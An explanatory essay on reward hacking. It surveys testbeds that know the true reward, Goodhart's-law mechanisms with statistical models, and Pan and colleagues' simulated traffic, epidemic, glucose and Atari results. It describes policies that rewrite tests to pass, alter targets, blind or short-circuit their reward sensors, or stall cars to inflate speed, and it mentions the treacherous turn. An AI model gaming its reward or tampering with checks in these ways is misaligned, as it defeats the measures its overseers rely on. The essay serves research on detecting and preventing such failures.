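# Which proxy errors do testbeds with a known true reward contain, and which do they leave out?

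## What does a testbed with a known true reward measure?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that earned high rewards become more frequent. The system, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions or prompts into answers, is called the policy. The method does not require the reward to describe what the designers want, and the reward is usually a stand-in, which researchers call a proxy.

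A video site would like its recommendations to leave viewers better off, but its server logs don't record well-being, so engineers reward the recommender for clicks or minutes watched. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this example and cites evidence that YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction. Watch time and satisfaction probably rise together for a while, since people do leave bad videos. They stop rising together when the recommender finds videos that people keep watching but don't enjoy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward, the score that defines success, flat or lower. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have divided the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal,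 causal and adversarial.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the sources of proxy rewards for language models. People may compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model then learns to predict which answer they would choose. Another language model may judge the answers. In mathematics and programming, a verifier, such as a suite of tests, can check the answer. Wang and colleagues define the error of any such source, for each prompt and answer, as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Nobody can calculate this error in ordinary training, because nobody observes the true reward.

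In a testbed with a known true reward, experimenters define two rewards for the same task, the true reward and a proxy. They write the proxy by hand or learn it from data, then train a policy to increase it, keeping the true reward out of the training loop. They score the policy's behaviour with both rewards and plot the scores against the amount of optimisation, which may be the number of training steps, the size of the policy's network, or the number of candidate answers from which the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, explain that such testbeds are needed because most recent cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in leading companies' models, which outsiders can't retrain to find the cause.

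*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sketches a pattern that such plots often show, in which both curves rise at first and then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a recent example in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. The proxy was the weighted share of criteria on a written list, a rubric, that a cheap judge marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%.

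Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' curves, because the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. They rely on the curves' directions instead. A fixed bias in one judge would shift its curve by a constant, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the directions could still be misleading if the stronger judge's errors shifted as the policy changed, so they also examined which criteria the weaker judge over-credited and how the answers changed. The stricter kind of testbed avoids this difficulty by making the true reward exact.

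### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned the idea of a bad proxy into a definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about the rooms equally, so the true reward is one point per clean room. The proxy gives one point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms.

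| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point of proxy reward but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two policies on a similar task in a small gridworld. Before training anything, the experimenters hand-coded one policy that hides dirt and one that carries it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The hiding policy averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward, while the policy that uses the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Taken literally, these averages meet the definition, but only just, because the proxy difference is within the noise. Even a near-tie is a problem, because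 training on this proxy would not discourage a policy from hiding dirt.

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic on half its runs, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, while the second scores higher on the true reward.

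Under the general theorem, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, agree on the best policy and on the worst. A biased coin can choose between those two policies, and as the bias varies, the score of the mixture moves continuously from lowest to highest under both rewards. Any other policy therefore scores the same as some mixture under R₁ and some mixture under R₂. If those mixtures differ, the policy and any mixture between them form a hackable pair, because the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. The rewards are unhackable only if they match every policy to the same mixture, which means they rank all policies identically.

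Almost any proxy that a designer would write is therefore hackable, so we would learn very little from an experiment that showed only this. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run is likely to visit, such as a pair that includes a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change but earns a poor dishwashing score. A testbed has a narrower and more useful purpose. It measures whether a particular training method, starting from a particular policy, moves toward behaviour on which the two rewards disagree, and how much true reward it loses on the way. The answer varies by proxy, and the true reward fell under five of the nine that Pan and colleagues wrote.

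*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the strict definition fails to separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. For example, the negative of the true reward also counts as hackable, though nobody would choose it as a proxy. Its own definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary pattern of behaviour such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

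Whether a run counts as hacking depends on the definition. Suppose the true reward rises to a peak and then loses half of that gain, while the proxy keeps rising. The policies at the peak and at the end form a hackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the run hacking, because they compare the final policy with the starting policy, and the true reward has improved overall. Their threshold suits a designer who wants to know whether training did net harm. For studying how a proxy fails, the decline after the peak is informative whether or not the true reward ends below its starting value.

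### Four families of testbed

The oldest way to get an exact true reward is to use a simulator and write one formula for the true reward and another for the proxy. Pan and colleagues did this with simulators of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, along with an Atari game. In one traffic task, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway, and the policy controls some of the cars. The true reward penalises average commute time, and the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commute time because the cars on the ramp were stuck there. The simulator tracks every car, so evaluating both formulas takes almost no compute.

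A second family of testbeds replaces the written proxy with a learned one. In real training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. In these testbeds, a large reward model, called the gold model, labels the pairs of answers instead. A proxy model learns from those labels, the policy optimises against the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) adopted this arrangement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses it, comparing proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, some with noise added to the labels. The true reward in these experiments is exact because it is defined as the gold model's score, so even the gold model's mistakes count as correct.

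In small worlds with a corruptible signal, the reward formula may be sensible while the reading that reaches the policy is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalised this by giving every state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into an observed one. In its example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built playable versions on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one, the policy's task is to water tomatoes, and it is rewarded for the number that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, it sees only watered tomatoes. A hidden performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao have since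 converted these worlds into text so that language models can act in them.

The newest family consists of coding tasks with a hidden correctness check. In *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), a language model receives some numbers and a target and must combine the numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals the target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A model can earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test to approve everything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as hacked when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which gives a rate of cheating as well as a curve for each reward. Of the eight models they trained directly on this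 proxy, only two learned to exploit it.

### What a computable true reward may leave out

All four families depend on a true reward that the experimenters can easily compute many times. Khalifa and colleagues say that the proxy and true reward must be able to diverge, and that the true reward must stay exact and easy to compute. They argue that ordinary mathematics training doesn't meet the first requirement because matching the right answer is nearly the same as the goal. Realistic software environments where advanced systems act through tools offer plenty of loopholes, but judging the systems' work there is expensive, requires human discretion and often depends on a company's private infrastructure.

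The need for a known true reward may decide which errors get studied. Commute times, watered tomatoes and arithmetic are easy to score, but no formula determines whether a piece of medical advice was wise or whether a rater understood the answer she approved. Leike and colleagues left out problems of reward learning and of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check. They considered these problems important but found them harder to express as gridworlds. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that a gold model cannot represent the difference between what human labels reward and what people intend.

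Planting a flaw makes hacking easier to measure and makes it more obvious that the designer chose which errors to include. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into a judge's scores. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) place temptations such as a hidden solution file inside text-based games, and their software flags any policy that opens the file. By their definition, the designer of a suitable environment must specify the hacks in advance, and a program must detect them without fail. The method misses any exploit the designer didn't think of, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which applies it to command-line tasks, presents its rates as lower bounds.

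The computable errors in these testbeds are a selected sample, but they can still represent other proxy errors if they contain the same mechanisms. If a badly weighted formula and a misled rater fail by the same mechanism, for example, experiments on the formula teach us something about the rater. Khalifa and colleagues defend their testbed along these lines, noting that researchers have documented the same tampering with tests in companies' own training environments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) is more cautious about a similar design. It gives the model write access to its own evaluator to make hacking observable, and explicitly does not claim that production systems normally work this way. The doubtful cases are reward models with exploitable mistakes, human raters whom a policy misleads, evaluators who see only part of the work, and reward sources that change in response to the policy.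 In each of these cases, the true reward is hard to compute for much the same reason that the proxy goes wrong.

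## In what ways does optimising a proxy fail?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of the four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In the paper's basic model, a regulator (such as a government, a school or the designer of an AI system) wants to raise a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M. The regulator keeps only the states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

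### Selecting for noise

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imprecise measurement. Suppose that

M = G + X,

where X is random noise, independent of the goal. A candidate can reach a high M through a high G or a lucky X, so a regulator who selects for M selects for both. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height does help, but the best player at the time stood only 6'3", and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse.

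Let G and X each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among candidates with a proxy score of 4, the average goal value is 2. The two variables have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half the score. For independent normal variables in general,

E[G | M = m] = μ_G + (m − μ_G − μ_X) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

The left side is the average goal value among candidates that score m. μ_G and μ_X are the means of the goal and the noise. The fraction on the right shrinks the score toward the average. If both means were zero and the noise had three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 would predict a goal value of only 1.

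The predicted goal value is the same fraction of every score, so in the original example a score of 8 predicts a goal value of 4. Stronger selection keeps raising the goal value, though by less than it raises the proxy. Noise of this kind therefore can't produce reward hacking or explain a true-reward curve that peaks and then drops.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects on similar grounds to calling the regressional case Goodhart's law. Seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than players of 6'3", so selecting on height doesn't make it a worse measure than it already was. The post proposes reserving the law's name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable imprecision. In the comments, Manheim responded to this point mainly by referring to his later writing on how regressional and extremal failures differ. The objection seems right for normal noise.

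A regulator who knows how the noise behaves can also correct for it, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*. In their example, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is either exactly 10 too high or exactly 10 too low, with equal probability. A score of 10.5 almost certainly means a goal value of 0.5, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a goal value of 2, so a regulator who picks the higher score gets the worse candidate. Estimating the goal value from each score avoids this mistake, but the calculation is often intractable in realistic problems, and it helps only if the assumed distribution is right.

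### When extreme errors are common

With normal noise, two moderately lucky draws are much more likely than one extreme draw. The probability density of reaching a score of 4 as 2 + 2 is about 55 times that of reaching it as 0 + 4. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of financial returns, behave differently. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

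Suppose the goal value is still normally distributed, but the density of the error falls in proportion to 1/x⁴. A candidate could score 20 with a goal value of 10 and an error of 10, or with a goal value of 0 and an error of 20. An error of 20 is 16 times less likely than an error of 10, but a goal value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a goal value of 0. Almost every candidate with a very high score therefore has a huge error and an ordinary goal value.

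Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal value among the selected candidates returns to the average over all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average among the selected candidates grows without bound.

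As a safeguard, developers who train language models on human preferences usually penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. Suppose the starting model's answers have an error above x with probability 1/x³. A policy could give answers with errors above 100 once in a hundred times instead of once in a million. That would raise its average proxy reward by about 1.5, at a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gave answers with errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 times, the gain would be the same but the divergence would be only about 0.002. The penalty can therefore become negligible as the errors grow, even though the gain in proxy reward stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that for heavy-tailed errors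 some policies combine arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no divergence and no more true reward than the starting model. They add that other policies also earn high proxy reward, and that training may not find the ones in their proof.

The first three rows below come from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which covers several combinations of goal and error. The last row comes from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

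| Goal | Error | Average goal value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger when the goal value is small | Falls to its minimum, 0 |

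The decline in the power-law row occurs because candidates with low goal values need larger errors to pass the threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold, so the highest scores go disproportionately to candidates with low goal values. A strong initial correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

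The names for these outcomes vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the level case weak. They call the power-law case strong because its proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, so they call the power-law case weak. They call the normal case benign because the correlation fades among the selected candidates while the goal keeps rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) has since used "strong" in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. A claim of strong Goodhart can therefore mean that the goal has reached its minimum or only that it has started to fall.

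Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should not make it fall, yet Gao and colleagues had seen it fall in experiments with gold reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depended on the true reward. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

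Dependence can do damage even when both variables are normal. The fraction in the shrinkage formula then becomes

(Var(G) + Cov(G, X)) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2Cov(G, X)),

where the covariance, Cov(G, X), is negative if errors tend to be larger where the goal is lower. With Var(G) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy predicts a quarter of a point less of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this possibility by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, and they find that dependence then leaves the normal case benign.

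Optimising a proxy can fail even when its error averages zero at every goal value. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal with a standard normal distribution and an error that has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so even extreme selection can't raise the average goal value above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every goal value but a heavier tail at lower ones. Selection then drives the average goal value toward minus infinity.

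A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such an error could arise. A recommender adapts to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever it recommends, and the proxy underestimates how strongly they shift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The recommender with the highest proxy score had a goal score of 986, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539.

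Heavy-tailed error can't explain every kind of reward hacking. In the arithmetic task of Khalifa and colleagues, a test gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so the error can never exceed 1. A policy that cheats in this task has learned to produce a kind of attempt that the test reliably scores incorrectly.

### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the contrast between heavy and light tails as a question about regressional Goodhart. According to its discussion section, it assumes independent errors because of this focus. If the error depends on the goal or the situation, a proxy can be accurate in one region and badly wrong in another. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

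Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the observed range. Suppose the goal is x − x²/100, and a designer who has seen only values of x up to 5 uses x as the proxy. The proxy is off by at most 0.25 in that range. But the goal peaks at x = 50 and falls back to zero at x = 100, where the proxy is 100.

In a change of regime, the relationship between proxy and goal changes beyond some boundary, so even a perfect fit to the observed range would mislead beyond it. For example, wind speed rises with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". A pituitary disorder made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk, so the usual link between height and basketball ability didn't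 apply to him.

The region where the proxy fails can be so rare that it barely affects the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt, where the proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature.

| Answer | Frequency before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
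|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the proxy and quality correlate at about 0.88, because nearly all the answers are A or B and the proxy ranks those correctly. A policy that maximises the proxy always gives answer C, the worst of the three. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the proxy would count as reasonable and the result as hacking.

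These models describe where optimisation ends up but leave out the path training takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in small steps toward better-scoring answers. It proves that a bad answer can do harm even if its proxy reward is lower than the best answer's. If the bad answer's proxy reward is above the policy's current average, training can move the policy toward that answer and stall there for a while. The true reward then rises slowly, even though a policy that fully maximised the proxy would give the best answer.

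### Intervening on the system

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator changes the system, rather than choosing among existing states as in the earlier cases, and so breaks the connection that made the proxy informative. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. The post's test for this mechanism is whether the failure disappears when the regulator only samples cases with a high proxy value and doesn't cause the high value itself.

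Manheim and Garrabrant identify three places where a regulator may intervene. The first is a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, general test-taking skill affects scores on two different tests. If a teacher drills that skill, the remaining differences in scores come from other factors, and one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. The second is an intermediary between the goal and the proxy. Knowledge produces good exam answers, and good answers produce high marks, so handing out the answers raises marks without adding knowledge. The third is the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

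Causal failures can occur even when the regulator's theory is correct. A planner may have a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds across a region and still invalidate it by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. If the regulator has the wrong causal theory but only selects among existing options, without intervening, Manheim and Garrabrant class the failure as regressional or extremal.

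In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim predicts that causal mistakes will appear when AI systems are fully deployed, not in earlier, limited tests. He argues that test environments are usually well specified and that people choose the available actions with the causal structure in mind. Gridworlds with corruptible signals are only a partial exception, because their designers already know which path leads around the goal, whereas Manheim is concerned about paths nobody has noticed.

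Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, connect the mechanisms to the stages of building an AI system. A designer starts with wishes and chooses a formal language to state them in. Even the best reward function in that language will miss something, and Krakovna and Kumar class this gap as regressional. The function the designer writes may fall short of the best one, which leads to extremal failures. In a boat-racing game, for example, following the track was only a local optimum of the reward, and the policy scored more by circling and hitting the same reward blocks, which they call a change of regime. They class a reward that ignores whether a vase gets broken as model insufficiency.

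The last stage is the running code. If the policy can overwrite its reward, as in the Rocks and Diamonds gridworld, it can raise the proxy through a causal path that bypasses the goal, so tampering is a case of causal Goodhart. Krakovna and Kumar doubt the first boundary, because a badly chosen formal language could also produce systematic errors, which lead to extremal failures. They don't assign adversarial Goodhart to a single stage, since an adversary can exploit a gap at any of them.

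Demski and Garrabrant are less sure how to classify tampering, which means seizing the reward signal. They suggest it might be causal, because it breaks the link between the signal and the desired behaviour, or extremal, because ordinary actions leave the signal alone and only the very highest-scoring ones seize it. They leave open whether it is a fifth type.

### Agents with goals of their own

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial misalignment if the agent exploits a proxy without any incentive from the regulator. Their model takes its name from Campbell's law, which holds that the use of a social indicator for decisions attracts efforts to corrupt it:

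M_R = G_R + X, and M_A = G_A × X.

The regulator selects for its proxy M_R, and therefore partly for the error X. The agent knows this and moves first, keeping the states in which the product of its own goal G_A and X is large. In those states, G_A and X are either both high or both strongly negative. The regulator then discards the states with low X, and most of the remaining states have high G_A.

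*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the energy company Enron as a real example. Some electricity markets compute prices by a known method, so an owner of power plants could time maintenance to push prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

Cobra effects begin with an incentive. In a possibly apocryphal story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator adds its proxy to whatever the agent already wanted:

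new agent goal = old agent goal + M_R.

In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy by changing something the regulator had overlooked or assumed constant, such as the number of captive cobras. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy only by selecting cases that already score well. For example, a school that receives money for high test scores might admit only pupils who already test well.

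*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* finds the adversarial category too broad, noting that the other categories have statistical definitions while this one depends on the presence of an agent. It asks whether an AI system that corrupts its reward signal belongs in the same category as executives who inflate earnings reports to collect bonuses. Manheim largely conceded the objection, replying that he and Garrabrant had described this category as less clear than the others and in need of further work. He added that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. "Adversarial" describes who causes a failure, while the other terms describe how proxy and goal diverge, so the same failure can be both adversarial and extremal.

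### Is a policy trained on a proxy an adversary?

AI researchers use "adversarial" in at least three senses. In the prior-goal sense, as Krakovna and Kumar define it, an agent has a goal separate from the proxy and uses the proxy to achieve it. An example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system does what people want only while it lacks the power to take over. The proxy is good behaviour in training, and the system behaves well to serve its own goal.

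In the manipulation sense, a failure is adversarial if the policy actively manipulates its proxy, whatever its goal. Gao and colleagues use this sense, and they considered their models too weak to show such manipulation. A policy that rewrites the test used to check its answer would be adversarial in this sense, though Krakovna and Kumar would call the failure causal.

In the search sense, a researcher runs a program to find inputs that a model scores wrongly, and no agent in the environment needs to have goals of its own. Kwa and colleagues adapted a method for finding text that defeats a chatbot's safeguards and used it to look for text with high reward. Their best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced the sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from that model and gain only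 about 0.02 in average reward. A search can therefore find reward-model errors that ordinary training would be unlikely to exploit.

The senses can overlap. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of possible solutions will include some that pursue adversarial strategies, so a designer who searches it may select an adversary by accident. They expect regressional failures to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Adversarial behaviour is hard to observe in an experiment because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over.

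Ordinary reinforcement learning may already produce a cobra effect, depending on how literally we take the 2018 definition. Rewarding a policy for a proxy looks like an incentive, and a policy that finds an overlooked way to raise the proxy behaves like the cobra breeders. A network that starts with random weights has no meaningful old goal, but the equation still works if the old goal is zero. On that reading, adversarial Goodhart would be common in testbeds with a known true reward.

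The surrounding text in Manheim and Garrabrant supports a narrower reading of the adversarial category. They introduce adversarial failures as those caused by an agent with different goals, and separate them from failures caused by the regulator's own selection or intervention. A training algorithm that adjusts a network toward higher proxy scores can be seen as the regulator selecting a policy. On that view, the resulting failure is regressional, extremal or causal. Language models complicate this reading because they acquire tendencies from human text before reinforcement learning starts, and it's unclear whether those tendencies count as a goal the model already had.

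The narrower reading is more useful for judging testbeds because the two kinds of policy need different remedies. If a cleaning policy hides dirt only because the proxy rewards it, retraining the policy on a better proxy should make it stop. An agent with a goal of its own would have a reason to exploit the better proxy too.

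## Which of these failures do hand-written proxies produce?

A hand-written proxy is a formula, so anyone who also has the formula for the true reward can compare the two and see exactly how the proxy is wrong. Pan and colleagues set up nine such comparisons in four simulated environments. Researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking, but few had systematically studied when it occurs.

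In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars, while the rest follow a standard model of human driving. One road has an on-ramp, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The epidemic environment simulates a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, relaxes or keeps the current social-distancing rules. In the glucose environment, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the policy flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

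Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their proxies into three types. In a misweighting, the proxy has the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, the true reward might penalise long commutes and also hard acceleration, because it increases carbon emissions, while the proxy penalises acceleration too little. In an ontological error, the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by low average speed instead of long commutes. In a scope error, the proxy measures only part of the relevant area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

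Pan and colleagues tested how hacking depends on capability mainly by varying the number of parameters in the policy's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment. They trained the Riverraid policy for longer, let the traffic policy choose its accelerations more precisely, and gave the epidemic policy better information by testing more of the simulated population. In all three cases the true reward tended to fall as capability increased, though only slightly in the epidemic.

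As networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, at a size where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. They don't use the four Goodhart mechanisms, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of their results.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Type of error | True reward fell? | Sudden? | Goodhart mechanism (interpretation) |
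|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No | Regressional, loosely |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes | Regressional, loosely; the drop looks extremal |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes | Causal |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes | Extremal |
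| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No | Regressional, loosely |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes | Extremal |
| Riverraid | Penalises rough movement too little | Misweighting | No | No | Regressional, loosely |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting replaces the score | Ontological | No | No | None in general; causal where policies used a bug |
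| Glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No | Extremal |

The true reward decreased with one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. These results don't show that wrong weights are mostly safe, because Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight, and four cases are too few to show a pattern.

The type of error is what is wrong in the proxy's formula, so a reader could assign it before any training. The Goodhart mechanism is how optimisation exposes that error, which depends on the environment and on what the policy learns to do as well as on the formula. Four ontological errors can therefore lead to different failures, or to almost none. No row is adversarial in the narrow sense, because the policies started as untrained networks without goals of their own.

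### Average speed and the waiting car

The clearest causal case is the policy that keeps cars waiting on the ramp so that highway traffic never slows down. Some invented numbers show how this can raise average speed and lengthen the average commute at once. Suppose 21 cars each have 1 km to travel. If they all drive at 25 m/s, every commute takes 40 seconds. Now suppose the policy holds one car on the ramp for 300 seconds, which lets the other 20 drive at 30 m/s. Counting the waiting car's speed as zero, the mean speed is

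20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s.

The moving cars each need 33.3 seconds. Even if we count only the 300 seconds that the waiting car has already lost, the mean commute is

(20 × 33.3 + 300) / 21 = 46 seconds.

The proxy has improved by 3.6 m/s, but the average commute is six seconds longer. A longer wait doesn't change the proxy, since a stopped car's speed is zero however long it waits. The average commute grows with the wait, and passes the original 40 seconds once the car has waited for about 173 seconds.

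In ordinary traffic, high average speeds and short commutes occur together because a free-flowing road produces both. The policy instead gets its high average by keeping cars off the road. A planner who picked the hours with the highest average speed from records of human driving would probably find short commutes in those hours too. The failure appears when the policy causes the high speed, so it is causal by the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

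A causal failure can lower the true reward or leave it unchanged. In an example from Gao and colleagues, more informative answers are both longer and better. If a reward model learns to favour length, selection can produce longer answers that are no better. In the traffic case, the true reward falls because drivers on the ramp are delayed so that everyone else can go faster.

Laidlaw and colleagues' account of the same case sounds extremal. When they simulated a policy that imitates human drivers, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down when they optimised average speed, because the optimised policy reached situations that were very unlikely under the original one, such as a car stopping indefinitely on a ramp. The total penalty for commuting was about 25 times as large under the optimised policy as under the imitation of human driving.

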